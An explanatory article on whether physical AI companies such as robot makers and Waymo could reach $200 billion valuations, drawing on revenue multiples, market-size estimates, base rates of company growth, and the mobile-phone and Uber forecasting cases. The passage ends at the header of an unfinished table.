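# Will physical AI companies be worth hundreds of billions of dollars? Market size, software platforms and base rates

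## What the question asks and how companies are valued

Physical AI is learned software that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a self-driving car, a warehouse robot arm or a humanoid robot. The term is recent, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, is usually credited with popularising it, according to IBM's *What is physical AI?*. Much of this software runs on Nvidia's chips. Other companies prefer "embodied AI", and VerWey (2026), in *Physical AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a field that has not yet agreed on a name. *Physical AI*, a guide by Schadt, Niebuhr and colleagues from the consultancy Strategy&, splits what these machines do into sensing, decision-making and actuation: cameras and other sensors detect the surroundings, a model chooses an action, and motors carry it out.

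Venture funding for physical AI rose from $12.7 billion in 2024 to $21.8 billion in 2025, according to Sapphire Ventures' *Physical AI*, an investor's survey of the field. Many of the funded companies have little revenue, and their valuations make sense only if some of them become very large. Whether any can grow that large depends a good deal on which companies one has in mind.

### Four kinds of company

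Robot makers design and sell the machines. Some are young companies that build humanoids, such as Figure in the United States and Unitree in China. Four older industrial firms (ABB, FANUC, Yaskawa and KUKA) together hold an estimated 75% of the world market for factory robots, according to VerWey. Fleet operators keep the machines and sell the service they provide. Waymo, the self-driving company that Alphabet controls, sells rides. Robot software companies, such as Physical Intelligence and Skild AI, train robot foundation models, which are large models meant to control many kinds of robot across many tasks, and leave most of the hardware to others. Suppliers sell the parts. Nvidia is the best known, but VerWey also points to Harmonic Drive Systems, a Japanese firm with 80% of the market for the precision gears it makes.

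Companies often fit more than one of these categories. Tesla builds cars, writes its own driving software, runs robotaxis and is developing a humanoid. Figure builds humanoids and trains its own models. A robot maker that rents out its robots for a recurring fee ("robot as a service") starts to look like a fleet operator, because it keeps the machines on its balance sheet and pays for repairs. Sapphire Ventures warns that this can be hard on a young company whose robots sit idle or fail often.

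The kind of company matters because the money may not be spread evenly. Schadt and colleagues expect a physical AI market of about €430 billion a year by 2030. They assign roughly 20% of the value to foundation models and about a third to chips and memory, but only 7%, or about €30 billion, to all the companies in the world that build the complete machines. The consultants cite only their own analysis for these percentages, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. The ordering is more plausible, because far fewer companies can make the leading chips than can assemble a robot.

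### Who counts towards $200 billion

"Hundreds of billions" is plural, so the threshold here is $200 billion. Tesla passed it in 2020, when nearly all of its revenue came from selling cars. If Tesla counts as a physical AI company, the answer has been yes for years, but its valuation is very weak evidence about the value of robots unless the car business is valued separately. Nvidia is also far above the threshold, mostly because of its data centre chips.

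Waymo is harder to classify because it works only on physical AI but is an unlisted subsidiary. Outside investors have bought stakes in it, most recently at a valuation of $126 billion, which would have to rise by almost 60% to reach $200 billion. Figure, a specialised robot maker, was valued at $39 billion in its last funding round, so its valuation would need to grow about fivefold. The demanding version of the question, and the one that bears on current start-up valuations, is whether a company whose main business is physical AI can be worth $200 billion.

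### Market prices, funding rounds and reports of talks

These numbers are all called "valuations", but they are not equally reliable. A listed company's valuation is its market capitalisation, the share price times the number of shares. Thousands of people trade the shares every day, and those who think the price is too high can sell.

A private company has no such price. Its reported value is usually a post-money valuation, which is the price per share that investors agreed to in the latest round multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones. In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion at a $126 billion valuation, according to 中财网's *Waymo估值升至1400亿美元 自动驾驶龙头获资本青睐* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The new investors bought about 13% of the company, and the price they paid set the value of the other 87%. Figure raised $1 billion at a $39 billion valuation, so its new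 investors bought less than 3%.

That multiplication assumes every share is worth as much as the newest ones, which is often false. *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) examined the legal filings of 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. New investors commonly received preferred shares with protections that ordinary shares lack. In 30% of the companies, the new investors ranked ahead of all other investors for repayment, and in 24% they could veto a stock-market listing at a lower price. Valuing each class of share separately, Gornall and Strebulaev found that reported valuations averaged 48% above fair value and that 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion. Their sample predates today's robot companies, and such protections are worth less in a company that investors are confident will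 do well, so it would be wrong to cut every start-up valuation by a third. Still, the error always inflates the valuation, so a post-money figure of $39 billion is weaker evidence of a company's worth than a market capitalisation of $39 billion.

A figure from funding talks is weaker evidence still. In early December 2026 several outlets put Waymo's valuation at $140 billion. *웨이모, 1400억달러 기업 가치에 텐더 오퍼 추진* (황, 2026), a Korean market report, traced the number to Bloomberg and to unnamed people familiar with a plan for investors to buy shares from Waymo's employees. 中财网 reported in its headline that the valuation had already risen to $140 billion, but its article described early talks whose terms could still change. The plan involved about $500 million, or less than half a per cent of the company. The last valuation at which investors are known to have bought shares is $126 billion.

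### Revenue multiples

Investors often express the price of a start-up that has sales but no profit as a revenue multiple, the company's value divided by its annual revenue. For fast-growing companies they tend to use run-rate revenue, which scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year and so gives a lower multiple than last year's revenue would. For listed companies analysts commonly use enterprise value, the market value of the shares plus debt minus cash, so that two similar businesses do not look different only because one has borrowed.

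Multiples vary widely between industries. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, compiles them every year. The first two columns of numbers in the table come from NYU Stern's *Revenue Multiples by Sector (US)* (2026), and the last column is $200 billion divided by the multiple.

| US industry, January 2026 | Enterprise value ÷ revenue | Operating margin | Revenue needed for $200 billion |
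|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | 15.7 | 35% | $13 billion |
| Software (system and application) | 11.4 | 33% | $18 billion |
| Healthcare products | 4.8 | 15% | $42 billion |
| Whole market | 4.0 | 13% | $50 billion |
| Machinery | 3.4 | 16% | $58 billion |
| Trucking | 1.7 | 7% | $115 billion |
| Auto parts | 0.8 | 6% | $244 billion |

High margins earn high multiples because shareholders ultimately get profits, and a dollar of software revenue leaves far more profit than a dollar of auto parts. Growth matters because the price covers future years as well as this one. For a company that grows at a steady rate, the two effects fit into one formula:

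value ÷ revenue = net margin × share of profit paid out × (1 + growth) ÷ (required return − growth)

The required return is the yearly gain that investors demand for holding something this risky. If investors want 10%, the shares of a company with a 10% net margin that pays out 60% of its profit and grows 4% a year are worth 0.10 × 0.60 × 1.04 ÷ 0.06, or about 1.04 times revenue. Tripling the margin triples the multiple to 3.1. Raising growth to 6% instead increases the multiple to about 1.6, provided the company can grow faster without retaining more of its profit. A software company often can, because another copy of a program costs it very little, but a robot maker that needs new factories to expand usually cannot.

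Car makers do not fit the pattern. NYU Stern gives them a multiple of 3.9, higher than machinery's, although their operating margin is only 2.4%. Tesla, by far the most valuable car maker, is almost certainly the reason, because its shareholders are paying for something other than today's profit on cars. Much of the disagreement about physical AI companies is about which of the table's multiples investors will give them. A robot company needs about $18 billion of revenue to be worth $200 billion if investors value it like software, and more than three times as much if they value it like machinery.

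### Two ways to estimate a market

Judging whether $18 billion or $58 billion is achievable requires a rough estimate of how much customers could spend. This is usually called the total addressable market (TAM), the yearly revenue available if every possible customer bought the product.

A top-down estimate starts from a very large total and assumes a share of it. Sapphire Ventures does this when it describes labour automation as a market of more than $40 trillion a year, a figure it takes from Morgan Stanley, and adds that even a small fraction of physical work would make physical AI one of the largest markets ever. One per cent of $40 trillion is $400 billion a year, and a tenth of one per cent is $40 billion. The total gives no basis for choosing between them, so the estimate depends on the assumed share. The total also measures wages rather than what robot companies could charge. A customer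 will buy a robot only if it costs less than the labour it replaces, and if many companies sell similar robots, competition will lower prices and customers will keep most of the saving.

A bottom-up estimate multiplies units by price. VerWey reports that China installs nearly 290,000 industrial robots a year, more than Japan, the United States, South Korea and Germany combined, and that a robot of this type costs $20,000 to $150,000. China, the world's largest market for factory robots, is therefore worth roughly $6 billion to $44 billion a year. Even if one company made every sale at the top price, its revenue would fall short of the $58 billion a year that a machinery company would need to be worth $200 billion.

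The sceptic is partly right, because bottom-up arithmetic on today's products leaves out whatever nobody sells yet, and the case for humanoids rests on jobs that factory robots cannot do. But bottom-up estimates can also be too high when the unit numbers come from a company's plans. Foxconn, the electronics manufacturer, announced in 2011 that it would deploy a million robots by 2014, but VerWey writes that it had deployed 40,000 by 2016.

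Published market sizes also differ because their compilers count different things. VerWey cites a value of $20–23 billion for the AI robotics market in 2025. Sapphire Ventures, citing Morgan Stanley, gives about $138 billion for physical AI in 2026. The International Federation of Robotics, whose statistics VerWey uses, does not class self-driving cars or drones as robots, while Schadt and colleagues make autonomous driving the largest part of their total, at €171 billion. VerWey considers the market numbers speculative and poorly defined.

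### From a future value to a price today

Someone who buys shares in a robot company today is paying for what it might be worth years from now. A simple sum connects the two:

value today = probability of success × future revenue × future multiple ÷ (1 + required return)^years

Suppose success means a company worth $300 billion in ten years. That would take about $26 billion of revenue at the software multiple, or about $87 billion at the machinery multiple. If success were certain and investors required a return of 10% a year, the company would be worth $300 billion ÷ 1.10^10, or about $116 billion, today. If its price is $20 billion and failure would leave the shares worthless, buyers are acting as though the chance of success were 20 ÷ 116, or about 17%. Working back from a price to what would have to be true to justify it is called a reverse valuation.

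The implied chance depends heavily on the required return. At 20% a year, the same $300 billion is worth only about $48 billion today, and the implied chance rises to about 41%. Lenders charged Waymo 5.25 percentage points over the benchmark rate on its first loan, $5 billion in October 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*. With a benchmark near 4%, that is more than 9% a year, and lenders are repaid before shareholders receive anything. A required return of 10% therefore looks low for shares in Waymo, and lower still for shares in a start-up with hardly any sales. But venture investors aim for 20% or more partly because they know that most of their companies will fail. The formula already accounts for failure, so using their target rate as well counts some of the same risk twice. There is no exact answer, but 15%, which gives an implied chance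 of 27%, may be a fair compromise for a start-up.

Time matters almost as much. At a 10% return, if the $300 billion arrives in fifteen years instead of ten, the implied chance of success rises from 17% to 28%. This matters because, as Sapphire Ventures itself puts it, robots have been "two years away" for about two decades. A larger payoff lowers the implied chance. If success meant $1 trillion in ten years, a price of $20 billion would imply only about a 5% chance, so a buyer can think a company will probably fail and still consider the shares cheap.

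The calculation also leaves out dilution. Companies that build robots or run fleets spend heavily before they earn much, and they raise the money by selling new shares, which shrinks the stake of today's buyer. Suppose the company in the example sells 15% of itself in each of three later rounds. Today's shareholders will then have a stake about 61% of its original size, and the chance needed to justify a $20 billion price rises from 17% to 28% at a 10% return, and from 41% to 67% at 20%.

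## How often companies reach hundreds of billions

In the worked examples above, a $20 billion price required a 17% to 67% chance of success, depending on the return investors want and how many new shares the company sells along the way. Such a number can be checked against the base rate, which is how often the same outcome has occurred in a comparable group of past cases. In *The Base Rate Book*, a Credit Suisse handbook, Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd (2016) argued that executives and investors trust their own experience too much and past frequencies too little. The comparable group is hard to choose, and for physical AI the choice can change the base rate by a factor of about thirty.

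### Companies above $200 billion today

PwC's *Global Top 100 companies* (2026) shows that 76 listed companies were worth more than $200 billion on 31 March 2026, up from a little over 60 a year earlier.

| Sector | Companies above $200 billion | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Information technology | 17 | Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft |
| Financials | 15 | JPMorgan Chase, Visa |
| Consumer staples | 9 | Walmart, Coca-Cola |
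| Communication services | 8 | Alphabet, Meta |
| Health care | 8 | Eli Lilly, Roche |
| Consumer discretionary | 7 | Amazon, Tesla |
| Industrials | 6 | Caterpillar, General Electric |
| Energy | 5 | Saudi Aramco, Exxon Mobil |
| Materials | 1 | Linde |

None of the 76 companies earns most of its revenue from robots or driverless vehicles. The closest was Intuitive Surgical, which makes surgical robots and ranked 100th at $164 billion.

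The number of companies worth more than $200 billion changes quickly. According to EY's *US tech companies continue to dominate global stock markets* (2026), the engineering group ABB ranked 99th on 30 June at $196.6 billion, so as many as 98 companies may have been above $200 billion by then. Rising share prices had lifted about twenty of them past that level in three months. The threshold also becomes easier to reach over longer periods. In PwC's figures, the 100th largest company was worth $71 billion in 2016 and $164 billion in 2026, a rise of almost 9% a year. At that rate, the 100th largest would be worth about $380 billion in 2036, so a forecast that a robot company will be worth $200 billion that year is a weaker claim than it sounds today.

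Most of these companies are old. Leaving out spin-offs, mergers, holding companies and state firms, only eight of the 76 started after 1995: Netflix, Alphabet, Tencent, Alibaba, Tesla, Palantir, Meta and the Chinese battery maker CATL. SpaceX, founded in 2002, joined them on 12 June 2026, when it listed at about $1.7 trillion, according to the data provider Multiples.vc. It had merged with the AI company xAI in February, so rockets and satellites account for only part of that price. Investors also valued ByteDance, OpenAI and Anthropic above $200 billion while they were still private. That makes twelve new companies worldwide in thirty years, or one every two and a half years.

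Only three of the twelve (Tesla, CATL and SpaceX) mainly make physical things, which is about one a decade. Suppose five robot start-ups each had a price implying a 27% chance (the compromise figure from the worked example) of reaching $300 billion within ten years. Those prices would imply about 1.4 new companies that size in the decade, slightly more than the historical pace for physical products of every kind. That is optimistic but defensible, whereas twenty such prices would imply more than five, which is hard to defend. Three companies are a tiny sample, though, and the pace could rise if robots become as important as their makers hope.

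### Years from founding

The next table shows how many years each company took from its founding to first pass $100 billion and $300 billion in market value, in 2026 dollars. The estimates are accurate to about a year and are based on founding dates, past share prices and US consumer prices.

| Company | Founded | Years to $100 billion | Years to $300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1975 | 20 | 22 |
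| Apple | 1976 | 30 | 34 |
| Nvidia | 1993 | 24 | 27 |
| Google | 1998 | 7 | 9 |
| Tesla | 2003 | 17 | 17 |
| Facebook | 2004 | 8 | 11 |

Inflation matters most for Google. Its market value passed $300 billion in nominal terms in 2013, 15 years after its founding. But $300 billion in 2026 buys about what $190 billion bought in 2007, and Google was worth that much by the end of 2007.

Google is the only one of the six that would have met the ten-year deadline in the worked example, though Facebook came close. Both sold advertising through software. The companies that sold physical products took 17 years or more, and so did Microsoft. Companies that grew slowly at first have still become enormously valuable. Nvidia took 24 years to reach $100 billion, then passed $4 trillion about eight years later, in July 2025, according to Global Finance's *World's Largest Companies In 2026*. An investor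 may be right about a robot company's eventual value and still lose money by paying a price that assumes it will get there in ten years when it takes twenty-five.

The histories of these six successful companies are useful for timing but not for estimating how likely success was, because the table leaves out the thousands of companies that started in the same years and never came close.

### How fast sales grow

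Tesla's market value rose from $100 billion to $300 billion in about six months of 2020, while its sales barely changed. Sales growth is a steadier measure, and long-run records of it cover ordinary companies as well as famous ones.

*Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026), a paper from Morgan Stanley's investment arm, uses that record to test a forecast by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In autumn 2025 OpenAI projected that its revenue would grow from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or 108% a year. The paper measures five-year sales growth between 1950 and 2024 for US public companies that started each period with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion, in 2024 dollars. Across 18,897 five-year periods from 2,229 companies, growth averaged 7.0% a year, and no company reached 108%.

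The chance may be above zero even though no case succeeded. A common rule of thumb, 3 divided by the number of cases, puts its upper limit at 0.016%. That limit is too low because the same company appears in many overlapping periods. Counting each company once raises it to 0.13%, or about one in 750. Mauboussin and Callahan calculate that the forecast is about 9.5 standard deviations above the average, but they warn that growth rates do not follow a bell curve. About one company in a thousand grew by 55–60% a year, which would be practically impossible if they did.

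The result is similar from other starting points. OpenAI expected about $13 billion of revenue in 2025 and forecast $200 billion for 2030, which implies growth of 73% a year. No company that began with even $6.5 billion of sales had grown that fast. A follow-up by Morgan Stanley (2026) adjusted the record for inflation. This lowered average growth to 3.7% a year but left OpenAI's forecast about as extreme. According to Morgan Stanley's summary of the follow-up, most of the fastest-growing companies in the record achieved that growth by buying other companies.

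Mauboussin and Callahan start from the base rate and adjust the odds for new evidence. Oracle expected its cloud revenue to grow from $10 billion to $166 billion in five years, faster than any company of that size had grown. But it had signed contracts for much of that revenue, and they accept this as a reason to put its odds above the base rate. A robot maker's binding orders would deserve similar weight, but its production targets would not.

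The same arithmetic applies to a robot company that already has $2 billion of sales. To be worth $200 billion at the software multiple in the first section, it needs $18 billion of revenue. Reaching that in five years takes growth of 55% a year, at the edge of what the record contains. At the machinery multiple it needs $58 billion, or growth of 96% a year, close to the rate that no company has managed. Over ten years, the required rates fall to 25% and 40%, which are rare but much less extreme.

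Some of the largest companies have grown at those ten-year rates. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*, seven US companies in the past fifty years went from about $10 billion of revenue to $100 billion within roughly a decade, without relying mainly on acquisitions. Tesla and Meta took seven years, Nvidia, Apple and Amazon eight, Walmart nine and Google ten. Their median growth rate was about 30% a year. Epoch AI, a research group, relied largely on AI models to find the cases and checked only some by hand, so it may have missed some. The list shows that companies selling physical products can grow quickly. Tesla, which builds cars in its own factories, grew as fast as Meta, though their profit margins differ far more.

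### Where shareholders' gains come from

Hendrik Bessembinder, a finance professor at Arizona State University, measured how many more dollars each US-listed company has earned for its shareholders than they would have made from Treasury bills, which are safe, short-term US government debt. His best-known result is that about 4% of stocks account for all the net gain since 1926 (W. P. Carey School of Business, *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*). *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026) extends the record to the end of 2025 and to 29,081 firms.

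In the new data, 17,197 firms, or 59%, did worse than Treasury bills and cost their shareholders $10.7 trillion. Another 10,802 did better, and their gains cancelled those losses, so it is wrong to read the 4% result as meaning that the other 96% lost money. The gains of the remaining 1,082 firms, or 3.7%, equal the whole net gain of $91 trillion. Gains are also becoming more concentrated. Forty-six firms produced half of the total for the century, compared with 89 when Bessembinder's data ended in 2016. In the nine years after 2016, 13 firms produced half of the gains, and Nvidia alone produced 9%. The school's page reports a similar pattern worldwide, with 2.4% of firms accounting for all net gains in a study of 64,000 stocks from 1991 to 2020.

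These are gains after a company lists on the stock market, so they do not give the chance that a private robot company will reach $200 billion. With returns this lopsided, someone who buys shares in many robot companies can do well even though most disappoint, provided the group includes the rare winner, while someone who buys only one will probably lose money.

A company can also reach $200 billion and still be a poor investment. If Waymo were worth $200 billion in ten years, investors who bought in at its last valuation of $126 billion would have earned about 4.7% a year before dilution. That is barely more than government bonds pay.

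### Which companies to compare with

The share of companies worth at least $200 billion depends on which companies are counted. PwC's ranking places 49 of the 76 in the United States, and Stock Analysis' *Biggest Companies by Market Cap* counts 5,535 companies listed there, including some foreign firms. So just under 1% of companies now listed in the United States are worth that much. Dividing the same 49 by the 29,081 firms in Bessembinder's century of data lowers the share to 0.17%. The lower figure rightly includes companies that failed, but it also includes firms that disappeared when the economy was a fraction of its present size and $200 billion was out of reach.

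Unicorns resemble a robot start-up with a billion dollars in the bank more closely than either of these groups does. When the investor Aileen Lee popularised the word in 2013, she counted 39 American software companies founded in the previous decade that had reached $1 billion, about 0.07% of venture-backed software start-ups. Only Facebook was then worth more than $100 billion. Uber, Airbnb and Palantir have since passed that mark, bringing the total to at least four of the 39, or 10%. Two of the four, Facebook and Palantir, were above $200 billion in PwC's March ranking.

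| Comparison group | Size of group | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies listed in the US in 2026 | 5,535 | 49 above $200 billion | 0.9% |
| All companies listed in the US since 1926 | 29,081 | 49 above $200 billion | 0.17% |
| American software unicorns of 2013 | 39 | at least 4 have passed $100 billion | at least 10% |
| American software unicorns of 2013 | 39 | at least 2 above $200 billion | at least 5% |

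The unicorn figures are uncertain because one more success would raise either percentage by 2.6 points. The companies also grew during a long boom in technology stocks, and they sold software, so they could add customers without building factories. For a robot maker that has just become a unicorn, 5% therefore looks like a generous starting estimate of the chance of reaching $200 billion. A company already priced at $39 billion, like Figure, has cleared many of the hurdles that stopped other unicorns and deserves a higher estimate. But investors also pay far more for it, so the better odds do not by themselves make it a better investment.

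Headline prices make it harder to count companies worth $1 billion or hundreds of billions. About half of the unicorns that Gornall and Strebulaev studied were worth less than $1 billion, and for 14 of the 135 the headline value was more than double the fair one. They also estimated that ordinary shares, the kind that employees usually hold, were overvalued by 56%. If a start-up with a headline price of $200 billion were overvalued by the average of 48%, it would be worth about $135 billion. The error is probably smaller for the most successful start-ups, but a stock-market listing is still a much better test of whether a company has reached a given value.

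### OpenAI, Anthropic and the case against base rates

Judging by these frequencies, someone in 2021 would have given OpenAI and Anthropic each a very small chance of being worth hundreds of billions of dollars within five years, yet both reached that value. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, ten years after its founding, according to Harrison (2025), in *The Canonical OpenAI*. By June 2026 it had filed to list its shares at a target valuation of more than $1 trillion, according to the private-market research firm Sacra. Anthropic, founded in 2021, raised money at a $380 billion valuation in February 2026. It reached hundreds of billions faster than Google, the fastest company in the table of founding dates.

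Their sales growth has been just as unusual. Epoch AI found only four US companies in fifty years that went from under $1 billion of revenue to over $10 billion in three years: Google, Uber, the vaccine maker Moderna and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which is its current sales scaled to a full year, rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to about $65 billion in September 2026. The second figure comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), in which Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most people had been too cautious. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined run-rate revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed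 $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, had the largest AI company at $38 billion in September 2026, compared with Anthropic's actual $65 billion or so.

The $100 billion total mixes two methods of counting. According to Sacra, Anthropic records everything customers pay through cloud partners such as Amazon, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of some of those sales. This makes a precise comparison with the forecast difficult, but the forecast was still too low, because the companies beat it five months early.

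Mauboussin himself has warned against treating the past as a limit. In *The impact of intangibles on base rates*, an article by the Indian investment firm Marcellus, he argues that base rates mislead when the comparison group changes. Companies now invest much more in software, research and other intangible assets, which can spread to new customers more cheaply than machinery can. Amazon is an earlier example of a company breaking a record. According to interview notes in The Waiter's Pad's *Michael Mauboussin* (2018), he said that none of 313 comparable cases had matched the growth some people expected of Amazon. Amazon's annual revenue has since risen from $178 billion in 2017 to $743 billion, or roughly 18% a year, which would have met any expectation up to that rate.

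Base rates can fail badly, and they did for the companies whose technology is closest to physical AI. That should raise the odds for a robot company somewhat, but less than it first appears, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic are the winners of their group. A fair comparison also includes Inflection AI and Adept, which raised large sums to build general AI models but lost most of their leaders to Microsoft and Amazon in 2024. Todd's scorecard has a similar limit, since it covers AI models and their revenue. On GDP and employment, where AI has to change the rest of the economy, he notes that most forecasters expected little effect by now and were right. Forecasts about robots have more often been too optimistic, as with Foxconn's plan for a million robots.

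Machines also spread more slowly than software. As Mauboussin and Callahan point out, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months because they already owned phones or computers. A robot company has to build a machine for every customer. At $50,000 a robot, the $58 billion of sales a machinery company needs would mean selling about 1.2 million robots a year, four times the number of factory robots China installs annually. Mauboussin's argument about intangible assets therefore applies much more to companies that sell robot software than to those that build robots, for which the older record is a better guide.

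This difference is smaller than it was when software companies needed little capital. OpenAI's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was about minus $9 billion in 2025, and it expected minus $17 billion in 2026. Investors funded that growth, and they could fund robot factories too if they believed in the sales. The base rate for large projects is also unfavourable. Mauboussin and Callahan cite a database of 16,000 such projects, compiled by the economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg, in which 48% came in on budget and 8.5% were both on budget and on time. Projects made of many identical units tend to do better, which helps a company that can copy one production line many times but is less help to one that still has to redesign its robot every year.

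## Two market estimates that were too low: mobile phones and Uber

Base rates are little help with a product that hardly anyone sells yet, and investors who back such products like to tell stories about experts who got a market badly wrong. The most popular is about mobile phones. In 1980, as the story goes, AT&T, which then ran most of America's telephone network, paid the consultancy McKinsey to forecast how many Americans would have a mobile phone in 2000. McKinsey forecast 900,000, and the actual number was 109 million. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, repeated the story in *How to Miss by a Mile* (2014), a post on his blog, Above the Crowd, because he thought a finance professor had just made the same mistake about Uber.

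Both estimates were far too low. But Uber has outgrown the professor's forecast roughly ninefold, and its profits have not.

### The forecast of 900,000 phones

AT&T almost certainly did expect about 900,000 American subscribers, and McKinsey may have supplied the figure. According to *McCaw/AT&T History*, a small cable television operator called McCaw Communications found the figure in 1981 in projections that AT&T had filed with the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator. McKinsey's part is less certain because it rests on later retellings that disagree. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, like Gurley, says McKinsey forecast 900,000 subscribers in the United States. The newsletter So What? says the forecast was for the whole world, as The Economist did in 1999.

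Motorola, which made the equipment, also estimated too low. In 1980 it projected 207,399 wireless phones for ten large American markets in 2000 (Time, *Shocker! In 1980 Motorola Had No Idea Where the Phone Market Would Be in 2000*). If those markets held a quarter of the country's users, the true number was about 27 million, 130 times the projection. Forecasters came closer when the product already worked and they looked only ten years ahead. Corner (2013), an Australian technology journalist, recalls that the national phone company expected 200,000 mobile users within a decade of launch and had 250,000 by 1991.

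RCR Wireless, a trade publication, reports that American cellular service started in October 1983 and had a million subscribers less than four years later. The number of subscribers had therefore passed AT&T's forecast for 2000 by 1987.

AT&T had sold mobile telephony since 1946, and that experience probably contributed to its low estimate. The early phones were in cars and trucks, and the first two customers in St Louis were a chemical company and a building contractor, according to American Heritage's *Cell Phone Revolution*. Anyone extrapolating from such customers would have pictured a tool for businesses whose staff worked on the road. The service cost up to twenty times as much as an ordinary telephone and still had long waiting lists, according to *Nervous System*, a history by the consultancy BRG. With only six radio channels in St Louis at the start, AT&T could not serve everyone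 who wanted to pay, so its past sales reflected the supply of channels and were almost no guide to demand. Cellular networks removed that limit by dividing a city into small areas with low-power transmitters, so the same frequencies could carry different calls a few miles apart.

The other inputs were accurate in 1980 and then changed. *So What?* lists heavy handsets, poor batteries, patchy coverage and high cost as the reasons for the low estimate. Motorola's first handheld cellular phone weighed almost 800 grams and cost $3,995 in 1984, more than $12,000 in today's money. By 2000 a phone weighed a sixth as much, and operators often gave one away with a contract. The average monthly bill fell from about $97 in 1987 to about $45 in 2000, a drop of roughly 70% after inflation. Over the same period, total spending on mobile service rose from a little over $1 billion a year to more than $50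 billion. Prepaid phones, which needed no contract or credit check, brought in people whom nobody in 1980 had counted as customers.

A market estimate that a large company can reasonably ignore may still be big enough to make a start-up very valuable. Even under the low forecast, 900,000 subscribers paying $100 a month would bring in about $1.1 billion a year. That was about 2% of AT&T's revenue in 1980 but more than two hundred times McCaw's. McCaw went into cellular, and AT&T later bought the company for $12.6 billion.

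### Uber in 2014: $5.9 billion or $17 billion?

Uber matches passengers with drivers who use their own cars, and keeps part of each fare. In June 2014 investors put $1.2 billion into the company at a price that valued it at $17 billion before the new money, when its yearly revenue was about $300 million. Aswath Damodaran, the finance professor who compiles revenue multiples by industry, thought that far too high. Damodaran (2014), in *A Disruptive Cab Ride to Riches*, valued Uber in these steps:

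1. People around the world spent about $100 billion a year on taxis and limousines. At 6% growth a year, that would reach about $180 billion after ten years.
2. Uber would win 10% of it, or $18 billion in fares.
3. Uber would keep 20% of the fares, which gives $3.6 billion of revenue.
4. With an operating margin of 40%, it would make $1.4 billion of operating profit, and nearly $0.8 billion of cash after tax and reinvestment.
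5. At a required return of 12% a year, falling to 8% as the company matured, the cash from all future years was worth about $6.6 billion in 2014. Damodaran then took off 10% for the chance that Uber would fail, which left $5.9 billion.

The separate step for failure avoids counting that risk twice. The market figure was much less reliable, since about half of the $100 billion was Damodaran's own guess for countries where he had no data. His 40% margin was generous and would have put Uber near the top tenth of technology companies. He also published break-even points showing that either a market of around $300 billion or a market share of at least 20% would have justified the $17 billion valuation on its own.

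Gurley, an early investor in Uber who sat on its board, acknowledged that he had a stake in the answer, but he also had better information. He mainly objected that past taxi spending is the wrong starting point for estimating the market for a service that is cheaper and better than a taxi. In San Francisco, where Uber began, people had spent about $120 million a year on taxis and limousines, and Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, said that Uber's business there was already several times larger. New York had 13,605 licensed taxis, only about 15% more than the 11,787 it had in 1937, so taxi spending there depended on the number of licences as well as on what riders wanted. AT&T's limited radio channels had similarly hidden demand for mobile phones.

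Gurley also described a cycle that would keep prices falling. With more riders in a city, drivers wait less between trips, so fares can fall without reducing what drivers take in per hour. A driver who completes three $20 trips in two hours takes in $30 an hour, the same as one who completes two $15 trips an hour. Lower fares and shorter waits then attract more riders, including suburban couples going out to dinner, parents sending children to activities and travellers who would otherwise rent a car.

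A price cut increases the size of a market in dollars only if use rises by a larger factor than price falls. When the fare drops from $20 to $15, total spending rises only if people take more than a third more trips. Gurley told his readers that demand for Uber was very sensitive to price. Cohen, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, used almost 50 million UberX sessions to measure how riders respond to short-term fare changes. A 10% rise in price cut trips by only 4% to 6%, so a lower fare would have reduced spending in the short run. Over several years the response can be much larger, because people form new habits and drivers begin to serve new places. In remarks on its second quarter, Uber (2026) reported that trips had grown much faster in the American markets where it cut prices most, including Los Angeles and San Francisco. This is the company's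 account of its own strategy, and it covers trips, not dollars. Still, the growth of Uber's bookings since 2014 is hard to explain without a strong long-run response to price.

Gurley's boldest argument was that Uber could replace car ownership. He assumed that each of the world's roughly one billion cars cost its owner $6,000 a year, or $6 trillion in total. If services like Uber replaced 2.5% to 12.5% of that spending, they would gain $150 billion to $750 billion. He added a car-hire market three to six times its old size, for a total of $450 billion to $1.3 trillion.

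Damodaran (2014), in *Possible, Plausible and Probable*, agreed that Gurley knew more about Uber than he did, but noted that a director finds it hard not to believe the best about his own company. He valued the possibility that Uber would become an alternative to car ownership at $2 billion to $3 billion. He also doubted that success in one city would help Uber much in another, since more drivers in New York don't shorten waits in Miami, and he expected different companies to win different cities.

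### How much the market definition explains

Damodaran also ran Gurley's story through his own spreadsheet, with a market of $300 billion growing at 3% a year and a 40% share for Uber. This gave a value of $53.4 billion, plus $10 billion or more for the chance of replacing car ownership. Because Uber's profit in the model rises in step with the fares it handles in year ten, the effects of market size and share can be separated. After ten years, Gurley's market is about 2.25 times the size of Damodaran's, and Uber's share of it is 4 times as large. Together these raise the value ninefold, from $5.9 billion to about $53 billion. With Gurley's market and Damodaran's 10% share, Uber would have been worth only about $13 billion.

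But $300 billion was the bottom of Gurley's range for car hire alone. His own scenarios were for $250 billion in yearly fares, 25 times the $10 billion that Damodaran's figures implied for the 2014 market. The last two rows of the table show the results of running those scenarios through the same model with Damodaran's 6% growth.

| Version | Market in 2014 | Effect of market | Uber's share | Effect of share | Value of Uber |
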